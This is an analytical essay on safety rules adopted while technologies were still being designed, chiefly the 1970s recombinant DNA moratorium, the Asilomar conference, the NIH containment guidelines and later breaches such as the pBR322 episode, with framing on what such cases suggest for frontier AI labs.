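# Safety rules set while a technology was still being designed: cases from biotechnology, the internet, cryptography and medical devices, and what they predict for frontier AI labs

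## What it means to set a safety norm early, and how to judge whether it worked

A safety norm is a shared rule, voluntary or binding, about what a technology's developers must build in, test or refrain from doing to prevent harm. Regulators have often written such rules late. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. Sometimes, though, developers or their funders have agreed on a rule while the technology was still being designed. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now attempting something similar. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that many have published safety frameworks, which set out the model capabilities that trigger particular safeguards. Biotechnology,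 internet protocols, cryptography and medical devices offer several decades of experience with early rules. Some of those rules held, while others had almost no effect on what people built.

The design phase is the period before a technology comes into wide use, when its basic features are still cheap to change. Norms from this period take four main forms:

- A halt to certain work. In July 1974 a committee of scientists asked their colleagues to suspend a class of experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, according to Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*.
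- A safeguard built into the product. Biologists developed strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that, they believed, could not survive outside the laboratory.
- A required design procedure. US makers of medical devices must plan, test, review and document a design before production.
- A refusal to build a feature. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, declined to design its protocols for wiretapping.

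A norm's form affects how it can fail. Supporters of a halt must keep giving something up for as long as it lasts, and one defector can undo it. A built-in safeguard keeps working without renewed consent until somebody removes it, but it protects only as well as its designers understood the danger. A required procedure makes a company look for hazards but cannot guarantee that it finds them. A refusal binds only the people who refuse, so a rival may build the missing feature a year later.

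### The dilemma of control

The standard account of why timing matters is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology who wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his two conditions for avoiding harm. People must know that a technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change the technology to avoid them. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In the early years developers can change course easily, but nobody knows enough about the social harms to justify making them do it. Later on, people can see the harms, but changing the technology takes years and a lot of money.

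Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 people could have changed its design and use fairly easily, but they could not have foreseen smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but changing the car by then meant also changing the technologies that had developed around it, and many people had an interest in keeping things as they were.

Although a strict reading of the dilemma would make a well-aimed early norm close to impossible, Collingridge did not draw that conclusion. In his 1980 book, he recommends preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to reverse. His remedies also include keeping several technical options open and choosing designs whose performance tolerates error. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the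 dilemma far more than they engage with these remedies.

Croy raises a good objection to this. Making mistakes easy to correct costs money, and how much to spend depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge thinks nobody can predict. In 1908 no one could have worked out what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, or whether the monitoring was worth paying for. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees. That seems right, and it means that a norm that demands more needs more foresight. A six-month pause in one kind of experiment, for example, needs much less evidence than a permanent ban.

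There is also reason to think foresight is often better than the dilemma assumes. *Social Control of Technological Risks* distinguishes between a new technology and a new way of causing harm. A new industrial process may give off a familiar pollutant, and chemists can work out where that pollutant will go before the process spreads. On this view, harm is hard to foresee when the causal mechanism is new, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, already in large-scale use, destroy ozone.

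Lead in petrol fits the dilemma badly for a different reason. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts warned of the likely health effects in 1925, when leaded petrol was first reaching a wide market in the United States. There was still a chance to change course, but nobody with the power to stop the product did so, and the phase-out began only in the 1970s. An early norm therefore needs someone able to impose it as well as someone who foresees the harm.

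### Why early choices stick

Economists have a more exact account of the dilemma's second half, the growing difficulty of change, which they call path dependence. Puffert's *Path Dependence* defines it to mean that outcomes depend on the path of earlier outcomes and cannot be explained by present conditions alone. For example, the usual railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches comes from the coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Most engineers have since favoured a broader gauge, but new track has to fit existing wheels, and vice versa, so each replacement keeps the old gauge.

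*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs were appearing. Then touch typing arrived, and its teachers adapted it to QWERTY from the outset. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that offices had. By the mid-1890s QWERTY had more or less won. Rearranging a machine's keys was by then cheaper than retraining typists, so makers of rival machines switched to QWERTY.

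The cause is a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The economist W. Brian Arthur built a simple model of this in 1989, which Puffert reproduces. Each newcomer chooses between techniques A and B, and the payoff from each depends on how many people have already adopted it.

| Previous adoptions of that technique | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
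| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first person to arrive would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so they pick A. That makes A slightly better for the second person, while B still has no users, so the second person picks A too, as does everyone after them. Each person chooses the better option available at the time, but after 90 adoptions the next user gets 19 from A and would have got 31 from B if the same 90 people had chosen it.

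Many safeguards resemble technique B. Encrypting a message is of little use until the recipient has software to decrypt it, so the first people to adopt a secure protocol put in effort for little benefit. Adding the safeguard later, or retrofitting, is even harder, because by then everyone uses the insecure version.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets get stuck in this way very often. They argue that if people can see that B is better in the long run, someone has a reason to coordinate the switch. For example, B's owner could sell below cost until the thirtieth customer and recover the money afterwards. They also re-examined the evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was much faster and found that it rested on dubious experiments. The ergonomic studies they cite put its advantage at two to six per cent at most. This makes QWERTY a weaker example of an expensive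 error, but David's account of how the layout won largely stands. In reply to their general argument, Puffert says that foresight is usually poor when a product is new, which is when people would need it.

The disagreement is useful for thinking about safety norms because Liebowitz and Margolis in effect describe what an early norm can do. If a standards body or funding agency requires the first thirty adopters to use B, the trap in Arthur's model disappears. But the requirement helps only if B is the better technique, which the body or agency has to predict. If it predicts wrongly, the norm can lock in the worse technique. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

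### Five tests of success

People can mean different things when they call an early norm a success. In her study of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, Katja Grace scores the scientists' predictions separately from their actions, and the immediate goals of those actions separately from the final ones. Adapting her scheme to norms in general gives five tests.

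1. Was the norm adopted? Developers, or a body with power over them, must have taken the rule up as their own. An open letter that no laboratory, funder or standards body acts on fails here.
2. Was it obeyed? This concerns conduct, and good conduct may still be useless. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, draw on the *Challenger* disaster, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to argue that organisations can comply fully with their safety processes and still produce a catastrophe.
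3. Did it last? A rule that its makers relax because new evidence shows less danger has done what Collingridge would want. A rule that lapses because a competitor ignored it has failed.
4. Was the feared risk real? The danger may have existed, or it may only have been reasonable to fear it on the evidence of the time. Grace keeps these apart, since a small chance of a very large disaster can justify precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.
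5. Would things have gone worse without it? This asks what the norm itself changed.

The last test is by far the hardest, and writers often skip it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits the controls that came out of Asilomar with enabling decades of research "without a single documented public health incident". That record is what one would expect if the controls worked, but also if the research had never been dangerous, or if it was dangerous and everybody was lucky. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the same point about its list of well-managed risks, and concedes that a few decades without disaster may be too short a time to judge the risk of rare and very large disasters.

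Even a safeguard that reduces accidents may achieve little if a single accident would be catastrophic. Grace imagines organisms that escape from a laboratory about once a month, and safety procedures that halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures would halve the harm if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but if the first outbreak would destroy civilisation, they would only delay the expected date of that outbreak from about one month away to about two.

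An invented case shows how a norm can pass some tests and fail others. Suppose eight firms are developing a small indoor drone that cleans windows. A prototype cuts a technician's fingers, and before any drone goes on sale, all eight firms sign an agreement to fit every machine with a sensor that stops the rotors when a hand comes near. Inspectors find the sensor in every model. For five years hospitals see almost no drone injuries, and the trade press credits the agreement. Then a ninth firm brings out a cheaper drone with no sensor, and within two years the others have dropped theirs. Injuries stay just as rare, because all the firms had switched to soft rotors before launch to reduce noise, and soft rotors cannot break skin.

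The firms adopted the norm and obeyed it, but it did not last. The fear was reasonable when a hard rotor had just injured someone, but the drones that people actually bought were harmless, so the sensor prevented no injuries. An observer in the fifth year would still have had good reason to call the agreement a success. Its lack of effect became clear only after it collapsed, when drones without sensors went on sale for the first time and could be compared with the others. If everyone obeys a norm indefinitely, no such comparison is possible, so the most durable norms can be the hardest to evaluate. Evidence then has to come from places where the rule did not apply, or from accidents that the safeguard visibly stopped.

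### Which cases get remembered

The cases that follow come from four fields and were chosen because their outcomes differ. In some, developers built in a constraint before wide use. In others, somebody added it late and at high cost, or people announced a constraint and then ignored it. Successes alone could not show what separates success from failure, since the failures might have had all the same features. Geddes demonstrated this problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* by retesting three highly regarded political science studies on cases selected without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed each time.

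Choosing cases with varied outcomes does not remove the selection bias, because somebody still had to record each case. Grace notes that the main actions around Asilomar mostly met their immediate goals, but that this is perhaps unsurprising because people picked out those actions afterwards for their importance. Vermeer (2024) says that *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering chiefly because influential people already propose them as models for AI. This is a sensible way to check popular analogies, but it would miss a rule that three laboratories agreed on informally and forgot within a year. Such a rule probably left no documents either.

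So the share of successes among well-known cases very likely overstates how often early norms work, and nobody knows by how much. Some successes are also missing, because when a developer quietly decides against a harmful feature, there may be no dispute for a historian to find. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at the research group AI Impacts is trying to collect cases where someone gave up a valuable technology out of concern for harm to others, but by design it excludes cases where people went ahead. Comparing cases with different outcomes is more reliable than counting cases, particularly where two norms arose in the same field and only one held.

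## Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1976: a halt, a conference and containment rules

Molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA when the technique was only a few years old and had no practical uses. They first halted some experiments, then built a safeguard into the organisms they worked with. By 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major government funder of biomedical research, required its grant recipients to follow rules based on their recommendations.

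### Why a tumour virus in a gut bacterium caused alarm

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different sources. Talbot describes the basic experiment in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Bacteria often carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, separate from their chromosome. A researcher extracts a plasmid and cuts it open with a restriction enzyme, then cuts DNA from another species, such as a frog, the same way. When the researcher mixes the two, some of the loops close up again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The researcher puts these loops back into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. The foreign piece is usually one gene or less, under a thousandth of the cell's DNA, but the bacteria multiply quickly, so the researcher soon has enough copies of it to study.

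The usual host was *E. coli* K-12, a strain that biologists had grown in laboratories for decades. Other strains live in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals and can make human cells in a dish malignant. Nobody knew whether it caused cancer in people. It had contaminated early polio vaccines, so doctors had unknowingly given it to millions of people in the 1950s. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, reports no sign that the virus had harmed the recipients. Still, a gut bacterium carrying SV40 genes would expose people to them in a new way. If it settled in the intestine, or passed the genes to bacteria already there, it might spread a cause of cancer from person to person.

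### One cancelled experiment

Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to copy SV40 genes in *E. coli* and then study how they worked in mammalian cells. When she mentioned this at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971, Robert Pollack, who taught the course, insisted that the experiment stop and contacted Berg to say so (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

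The objection came from people used to handling dangerous microbes. Berg at first saw no real danger. The microbiologist Norton Zinder later offered an explanation, quoted in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010): most of the people entering the field had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the routine precautions against infecting themselves, let alone anyone else.

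Mertz gave up the project, partly because she already had doubts about genetic engineering in general. In October 1971 her colleague David Jackson joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube. That winter, after consulting the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Berg decided that his laboratory would not put the combined DNA into living cells.

This was a private decision by one laboratory, and the technique soon became much easier. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis found that the restriction enzyme *Eco*RI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so any two pieces of DNA with the right cutting sites would join easily. Mertz used the method to make SV40 recombinants, but destroyed them in an autoclave instead of testing them in bacteria.

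Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, then applied the method to plasmids that carry antibiotic resistance. By March 1973 they had recombinant plasmids multiplying in *E. coli*. Yi points out that Berg's halt on tumour virus work had inadvertently given them an opportunity. They broke no agreement, since none existed outside Berg's laboratory, but Mertz had lost the chance to be first.

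By then, other scientists were also worried about tumour viruses in general. Berg helped organise a meeting on the subject at the Asilomar Conference Center in California in January 1973. Francis Black of Yale argued there that progress against cancer might well be worth even five or ten deaths. Berg later had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and all of them had been exposed. Polio vaccines might account for some of those results, but the results gave little reason to think that ordinary laboratory habits protected people from the virus.

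### The 1973 warning and the Berg letter

Boyer announced the plasmid experiment at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973, although Cohen had wanted to wait for publication. A majority of those present voted to raise the hazards with the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's co-chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), wrote to the Academy's president, warning of "new kinds of viruses with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asking the Academy to set up a study committee.

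The Academy turned to Berg, who convened a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. By then John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy frog DNA in *E. coli*, which suggested that researchers could put genes from almost any organism into a bacterium.

In July the group published what became known as the Berg letter. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

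- Making plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that those bacteria did not already carry, or new combinations of resistance.
- Linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Mertz's experiment fell into this class.

The eleven signatories asked colleagues to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They also asked for an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting early the next year. The signatories included Cohen, Boyer, Davis and James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

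There were reasons to treat these two types differently from the rest. Foreign genes usually slow a bacterium's growth, so its competitors should replace it. In its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the NIH supposed that an engineered strain made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival. It calculated that the strain would fall to one cell in a million after 207 generations, or about eight days if the natural strain divided every hour. Antibiotic resistance is an exception, because it helps a bacterium survive wherever people use the drug. The signatories feared that tumour-virus genes might spread among bacteria in people and raise the incidence of cancer.

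According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed". Grace agrees. The signatories had not arranged any inspections, so this means only that nobody is known to have broken it. The request was also fairly modest, since the halt lasted seven months, scientists knew that a conference would reconsider it, and they could continue most other recombinant DNA work. Its success is decent evidence that researchers will accept a short and narrow pause, but weak evidence about longer or broader ones.

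### The Asilomar conference

The invitation-only conference met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, count 155 participants: 83 from US institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Specialist panels had prepared working papers on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. Some participants held workshops in their free time on building safer bacteria.

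The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day. In the final session the participants debated it section by section, proposed changes and voted by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume with suitable precautions, but that some experiments were still too dangerous to attempt. The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), listed three: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

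Grace reports that Watson, Cohen and Lederberg voted against the organisers' document. Watson and Cohen had earlier signed the Berg letter, though Watson soon changed his mind about it, and Berg had consulted Lederberg before halting his own work in 1971. The vote showed broad support for going ahead with precautions, but the organisers acknowledged disagreement about how large the risks were and what to do about them.

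The agenda also left out two subjects that worried many people, the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of recombinant DNA. The programme did include a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the conference's recommendations dealt with accidents in research. This narrow scope probably made agreement easier, because biologists could discuss how a bacterium might escape from a flask, and how to stop it, without first settling who should control human heredity. However, laboratory precautions do not stop a government from developing a weapon, or prevent harm from an application that works as intended. Mertz's own unease had been largely about such applications. She thought that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit.

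### Matching containment to risk

Containment means keeping an engineered organism from spreading. The participants at Asilomar agreed that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment, and that the standards should be stricter at the beginning. The NIH guidelines kept this principle. Singer summarises it as starting with high containment and changing it only when "substantial relevant information" justifies the change. The NIH also promised to review the rules at least once a year.

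The case for starting with strict rules is that a committee can relax them later, after some lost research time, whereas an organism that escapes under loose rules may multiply. According to the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer argued at a public hearing in February 1976 that people could stop making the pesticide DDT but could not recall a living thing that copied itself. He drew a stronger conclusion than the NIH did, and doubted that weakened bacteria would give enough protection.

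Estimating the risk was the hard part, because nobody had yet seen recombinant DNA cause any harm. An NIH committee first met the day after Asilomar and adopted the conference's recommendations as interim rules. It then argued over three drafts of its own, and in December 1975 settled the text by voting item by item. After a hearing and some revision, the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They replaced Asilomar's four broad classes of risk with specific combinations of physical and biological containment.

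Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. It had four levels, each of which included the precautions of the level below:

- **P1:** standard microbiological practice, as in a hospital's diagnostic laboratory.
- **P2:** restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for work likely to throw droplets into the air.
- **P3:** a separate laboratory at lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air flows inwards, with gloves and more use of cabinets.
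- **P4:** an isolated facility with airlocks, showers, treatment of all air and waste, and sealed cabinets that scientists reach into through built-in gloves. The United States had only a few of these.

Biological containment weakens the organism so that it should die if it gets out. For work in *E. coli* K-12 there were three levels:

- **EK1:** ordinary K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the foreign DNA. K-12 does not usually settle in the human bowel, but it can survive the journey through it, so a plasmid might still reach the bacteria that live there. The rules therefore allowed only plasmids that cannot promote their own transfer.
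- **EK2:** a host and carrier that researchers had weakened genetically. Laboratory tests had to show that the foreign DNA survived outside special laboratory conditions no more often than once in 100 million (10⁻⁸).
- **EK3:** an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or primates. None existed in 1976.

The bacteriologist Roy Curtiss, a member of the NIH committee, developed the best-known EK2 host, a strain called χ1776. By January 1977 the NIH had certified it for use with two plasmids. Researchers weakened such strains by making them depend on nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory, or making them sensitive to sunlight and bile.

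A test for EK2 had to check whether the weakened host survived and whether the foreign DNA moved into a hardier bacterium, where it could persist after the host died. The draft guidelines suggested mixing the weakened strain with two others, one that could help the plasmid move and one that could receive it. Researchers would grow the mixture without two substances that the weakened strain needed, then track an easily detected gene on the plasmid to see whether surviving cells of any of the three strains carried it.

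The protection provided by a survival rate of one in 100 million depends on how many bacteria escape. According to the guidelines, a typical accident would involve swallowing a few hundred or a few thousand. If someone swallowed a thousand, the chance that the foreign DNA survived would be about one in 100,000. But a litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, and if someone poured that down a sink, the same rate would leave about 10,000 survivors. A weakened strain therefore could not replace careful handling, and the guidelines always specified a level of physical containment as well.

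The limit was also less exact than it looks. The NIH acknowledged that its committee still had to define survival in terms of temperature, growth medium and other conditions. It warned that bacteria this weak might grow too poorly, even in the laboratory, to be useful for some research.

### How the guidelines treated Mertz's experiment

A researcher who wanted to put SV40 DNA into *E. coli* in 1976 would first have checked the list of prohibited experiments. It covered DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, genes for very potent toxins, and tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as a moderate risk. The institute rated SV40 as low risk, so the experiment was not prohibited.

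Next, the researcher would look up the source of the foreign DNA. For an animal virus, the guidelines required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Since no EK3 system existed, the researcher would have needed a weakened host and one of the country's few P4 laboratories. Once the researcher had isolated a recombinant and shown that it contained no harmful viral genes, the work could move down to P3 with EK2.

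The rules for this experiment had changed several times in five years. Berg stopped it in his own laboratory in 1971, and the Berg letter extended the halt to everyone in 1974. The Asilomar participants would have allowed it in a moderate-risk laboratory with a weakened host, roughly P3 with EK2. The NIH then raised the requirement. Its rules were generally stricter than Asilomar's, as the National Institutes of Health (1976) said when it announced them.

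For DNA from an organism's own chromosomes, the levels rose as the source became more like a human. These were the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher inserts a mixture of fragments from all of an organism's DNA:

| Source of the DNA put into *E. coli* | Containment required |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants that produce no toxin and carry no pathogen | P2 and EK1 |
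| Cold-blooded vertebrates that produce no toxin | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

The NIH gave two reasons for this order. First, any protein a bacterium made from the foreign gene would be more likely to affect people if it resembled one of their own. A stray bacterium that produced insulin, for example, might be dangerous. The second reason, which the NIH considered more concrete, was that tissue from a closely related animal might contain viruses able to infect humans. Embryonic tissue was less likely to carry them, so primate DNA from embryos needed only P3 and EK2. A researcher could also drop one level of physical or biological containment by purifying the desired fragment to 99 per cent and showing that it contained no harmful genes.

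This is a sensible way to rank dangers that nobody has measured, but the ranking rested largely on judgment. The committee split eight to four over whether embryonic tissue from cold-blooded vertebrates deserved a lower level. Critics attacked the draft from both sides. Allen Silverstone wanted to ban shotgun experiments with mammals and birds. Donald Brown complained that requiring EK2 before any such system was available amounted to an indefinite moratorium. Fredrickson accepted that the requirement would halt some experiments until usable strains appeared, and thought the caution justified. Scientists could help end the halt by building a safer organism, so those who disliked the restrictions had a reason to work on the safeguard.

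### Why scientists complied

The moratorium came before the funding rule, so the rule can't explain its success. The moratorium worked partly because the field was small and its leading members had imposed the restriction on themselves. The signatories of the Berg letter included people whose experiments it would delay. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of *Eco*RI, and Cohen had isolated the plasmid that made the first cloning experiments possible. Anyone thinking of ignoring the letter would probably have depended on its signatories for materials or goodwill.

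Scientists had already restricted access to dangerous materials in a related case. In 1972 Andrew Lewis, a government virologist, did not want to send hybrids of SV40 and a human virus to laboratories that could not handle them safely. Peterson reports that Lewis's superiors agreed to limit distribution of the hybrids, even though scientists customarily shared materials after publication.

The sponsors' standing also helped. The National Academy of Sciences backed the Berg letter, *Science* and *Nature* both published it, and Watson already had a Nobel Prize. Grace also lists the risk of legal liability as a factor that seemed to matter. Lawyers attended Asilomar and the programme covered legal concerns, but it is hard to tell how many scientists changed their plans because they feared a lawsuit.

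The threat of outside control is easier to document, at least by 1976. Fredrickson, the former NIH director, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". Opponents in several communities were threatening to obtain local regulations or bans if national standards did not appear soon. Fredrickson therefore issued the guidelines without waiting for the usual environmental impact statement. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT. For researchers who wanted to keep working, national rules written largely by other biologists were preferable to a ban.

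The guidelines added a means of control through NIH grants. An applicant had to estimate the hazards of the proposed work, state the containment it would use and certify that suitable facilities and training were available. The applicant's institution had to set up a biohazard committee to check the facilities. NIH reviewers then examined the safety plan alongside the science. The guidelines were not regulations and had little legal force of their own, but a laboratory that depended on federal grants could hardly ignore them. The NIH sent them to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. It also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment, which would show other scientists the precautions taken.

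The original rules bound only NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982), though other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grantees. The rules still did not cover American companies that used only private money. Singer expected these companies to comply voluntarily on a large scale, but the NIH had no grant to withhold if they did not. Britain had meanwhile written similar guidelines, which did not prohibit any specific experiment.

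## How the recombinant DNA rules held up once money was at stake

Recombinant DNA began to look valuable before scientists had agreed how to use it safely. On 20 May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that John Morrow, Cohen and Boyer had copied frog DNA in bacteria, and suggested that bacteria might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to patent the method. According to Yi, Cohen disclosed the invention to Stanford's licensing office on 24 June, a month before the Berg letter appeared with his and Boyer's signatures. Stanford filed the patent application in November, during the moratorium.

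The application broke no rule, since the moratorium covered only experiments, but it looked bad because Stanford scientists were asking everyone else to go slow while their university tried to secure ownership of the technique. Morrow refused to sign away his claim to be a co-inventor and asked how anyone could patent work that the NIH had mostly paid for. Berg, who was preparing for Asilomar, worried that news of the application would derail the safety discussion. Most participants seem not to have known about the application. Robert Helling, who had worked on the first plasmid experiment, asked Cohen about it at the conference, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

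In June 1976 Cohen defended the patent on safety grounds, saying that Stanford would require companies licensing the technique to follow the NIH guidelines. A licence could have been a useful point of control, because even companies with no NIH grant would have needed one, and Stanford could have withheld it from any that broke the rules. But Reimers had already conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint, and Yi finds little evidence that patenting controlled how anyone used the technique.

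### The pBR322 breach

By early 1977 the groups racing to clone the insulin gene included the laboratories of William Rutter and Howard Goodman at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, and Genentech, which Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson had founded in April 1976.

The NIH guidelines allowed researchers to use a new plasmid only after the NIH had certified it. At that point the NIH had certified just two for work with mammalian DNA. The UCSF researchers wanted a third, pBR322, which members of Boyer's laboratory had designed to be easier to use and less likely to pass between bacteria. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, gives the fullest account of what happened next:

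- **15 to 17 January 1977:** The NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322 but wanted more data before certification. Boyer phoned his laboratory with the news, and a colleague there phoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher in Goodman's laboratory. Ullrich, who apparently did not know that approval and certification were different, began cloning the rat insulin gene.
- **4 February:** Ullrich and others learned at a meeting that the NIH had not certified the plasmid. They made no new clones, but kept growing and examining the ones they had.
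- **1 and 2 March:** An NIH official confirmed to Goodman that pBR322 was still uncertified. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had cloned the insulin gene.
- **19 March:** Ullrich reportedly destroyed the bacteria, after Rutter had an informal phone call with an NIH deputy director. Letters between Rutter and Goodman give the date as 5 March.
- **18 April:** The NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9. Three weeks later the team sent *Science* a paper that described the work as done in pMB9.
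- **7 July:** The NIH certified pBR322.

The researchers destroyed the bacteria but kept the purified DNA and went on sequencing it. In their letters, Rutter and Goodman reasoned that the DNA itself was not dangerous. This was sensible as a point about safety, since DNA in a tube does not multiply, but keeping the DNA also let the team keep the scientific benefit of the forbidden experiment. Rutter and Goodman later testified that they had destroyed the DNA too, but a federal judge did not believe them.

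That testimony came in a patent dispute between the University of California and the drug company Eli Lilly. In 1995 the judge found that the data in the *Science* paper and the patent came from the pBR322 clones. Gilbert testified that the published DNA fragments began and ended at the same points as those clones, and that a fresh experiment would have been unlikely to reproduce these matches. Gilbert had been a competitor in 1977, but Ullrich and the university's own expert agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be chance.

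The judge also concluded that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the results. Goodman had contacted Eli Lilly on 9 March and met Genentech on 12 March. His notes of a call to Genentech three days later read: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

In 1997 an appeals court reversed the ruling that this conduct made the patent unenforceable, though it held the disputed claims invalid for another reason. In its opinion, published on Justia, the court accepted that the team "appears" to have used pBR322. But it held that a reasonable patent examiner would not have considered compliance with the NIH guidelines important. A scientist who broke the rules to get ahead would therefore not necessarily lose the patent.

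The breach posed no real danger. Tests finished in May 1977 showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems available, and safer than the plasmid that replaced it. How the NIH found out is more worrying. Rutter had kept his call to the deputy director informal to avoid the need for a formal disclosure. The head of the NIH's recombinant DNA office learned of the breach in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter at *Science*, phoned to ask about it. In October, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error, but by the dates above, they had kept the bacteria for at least a month. The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action.

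The NIH did use its money as a sanction in another case. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into the bone marrow cells of two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the required approval, and the NIH terminated several of his grants. Grants gave the agency power over scientists, but it had no inspectors and heard about both cases through rumours and the press.

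### Genentech's synthetic gene

Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind. Gilbert ended up using one in Britain to clone rat genes. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory and had seen regulatory breaches derail other people's projects, so in February 1977 he approached Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura at the City of Hope Hospital near Los Angeles about building an insulin gene from scratch.

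Biochemists already knew insulin's amino acid sequence, so chemists could work out DNA that coded for it and assemble that DNA in the laboratory. A synthetic gene contained only what its makers put there, so it could not carry the hidden viruses the NIH feared in human tissue, and the NIH did not restrict it in the same way. Genentech announced in December 1977 that it had made a smaller human hormone, somatostatin, by this method, and insulin followed in September 1978. Eli Lilly then signed a contract with the company. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) calls insulin the first commercial health product from the technique.

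The rule worked as intended against hidden viruses. The guidelines already allowed lower containment for highly purified DNA, and Genentech's synthetic gene took the same idea further. But the NIH had also worried that a stray bacterium might make a human protein inside somebody's body. Genentech had designed its bacteria to make human proteins, so the synthetic gene, if anything, increased that danger.

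### Private companies, Congress and Cambridge

The UCSF researchers had federal grants to lose, but privately funded companies did not. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that most of these companies still chose to follow the guidelines. In May 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could extend the rules to all research in the country.

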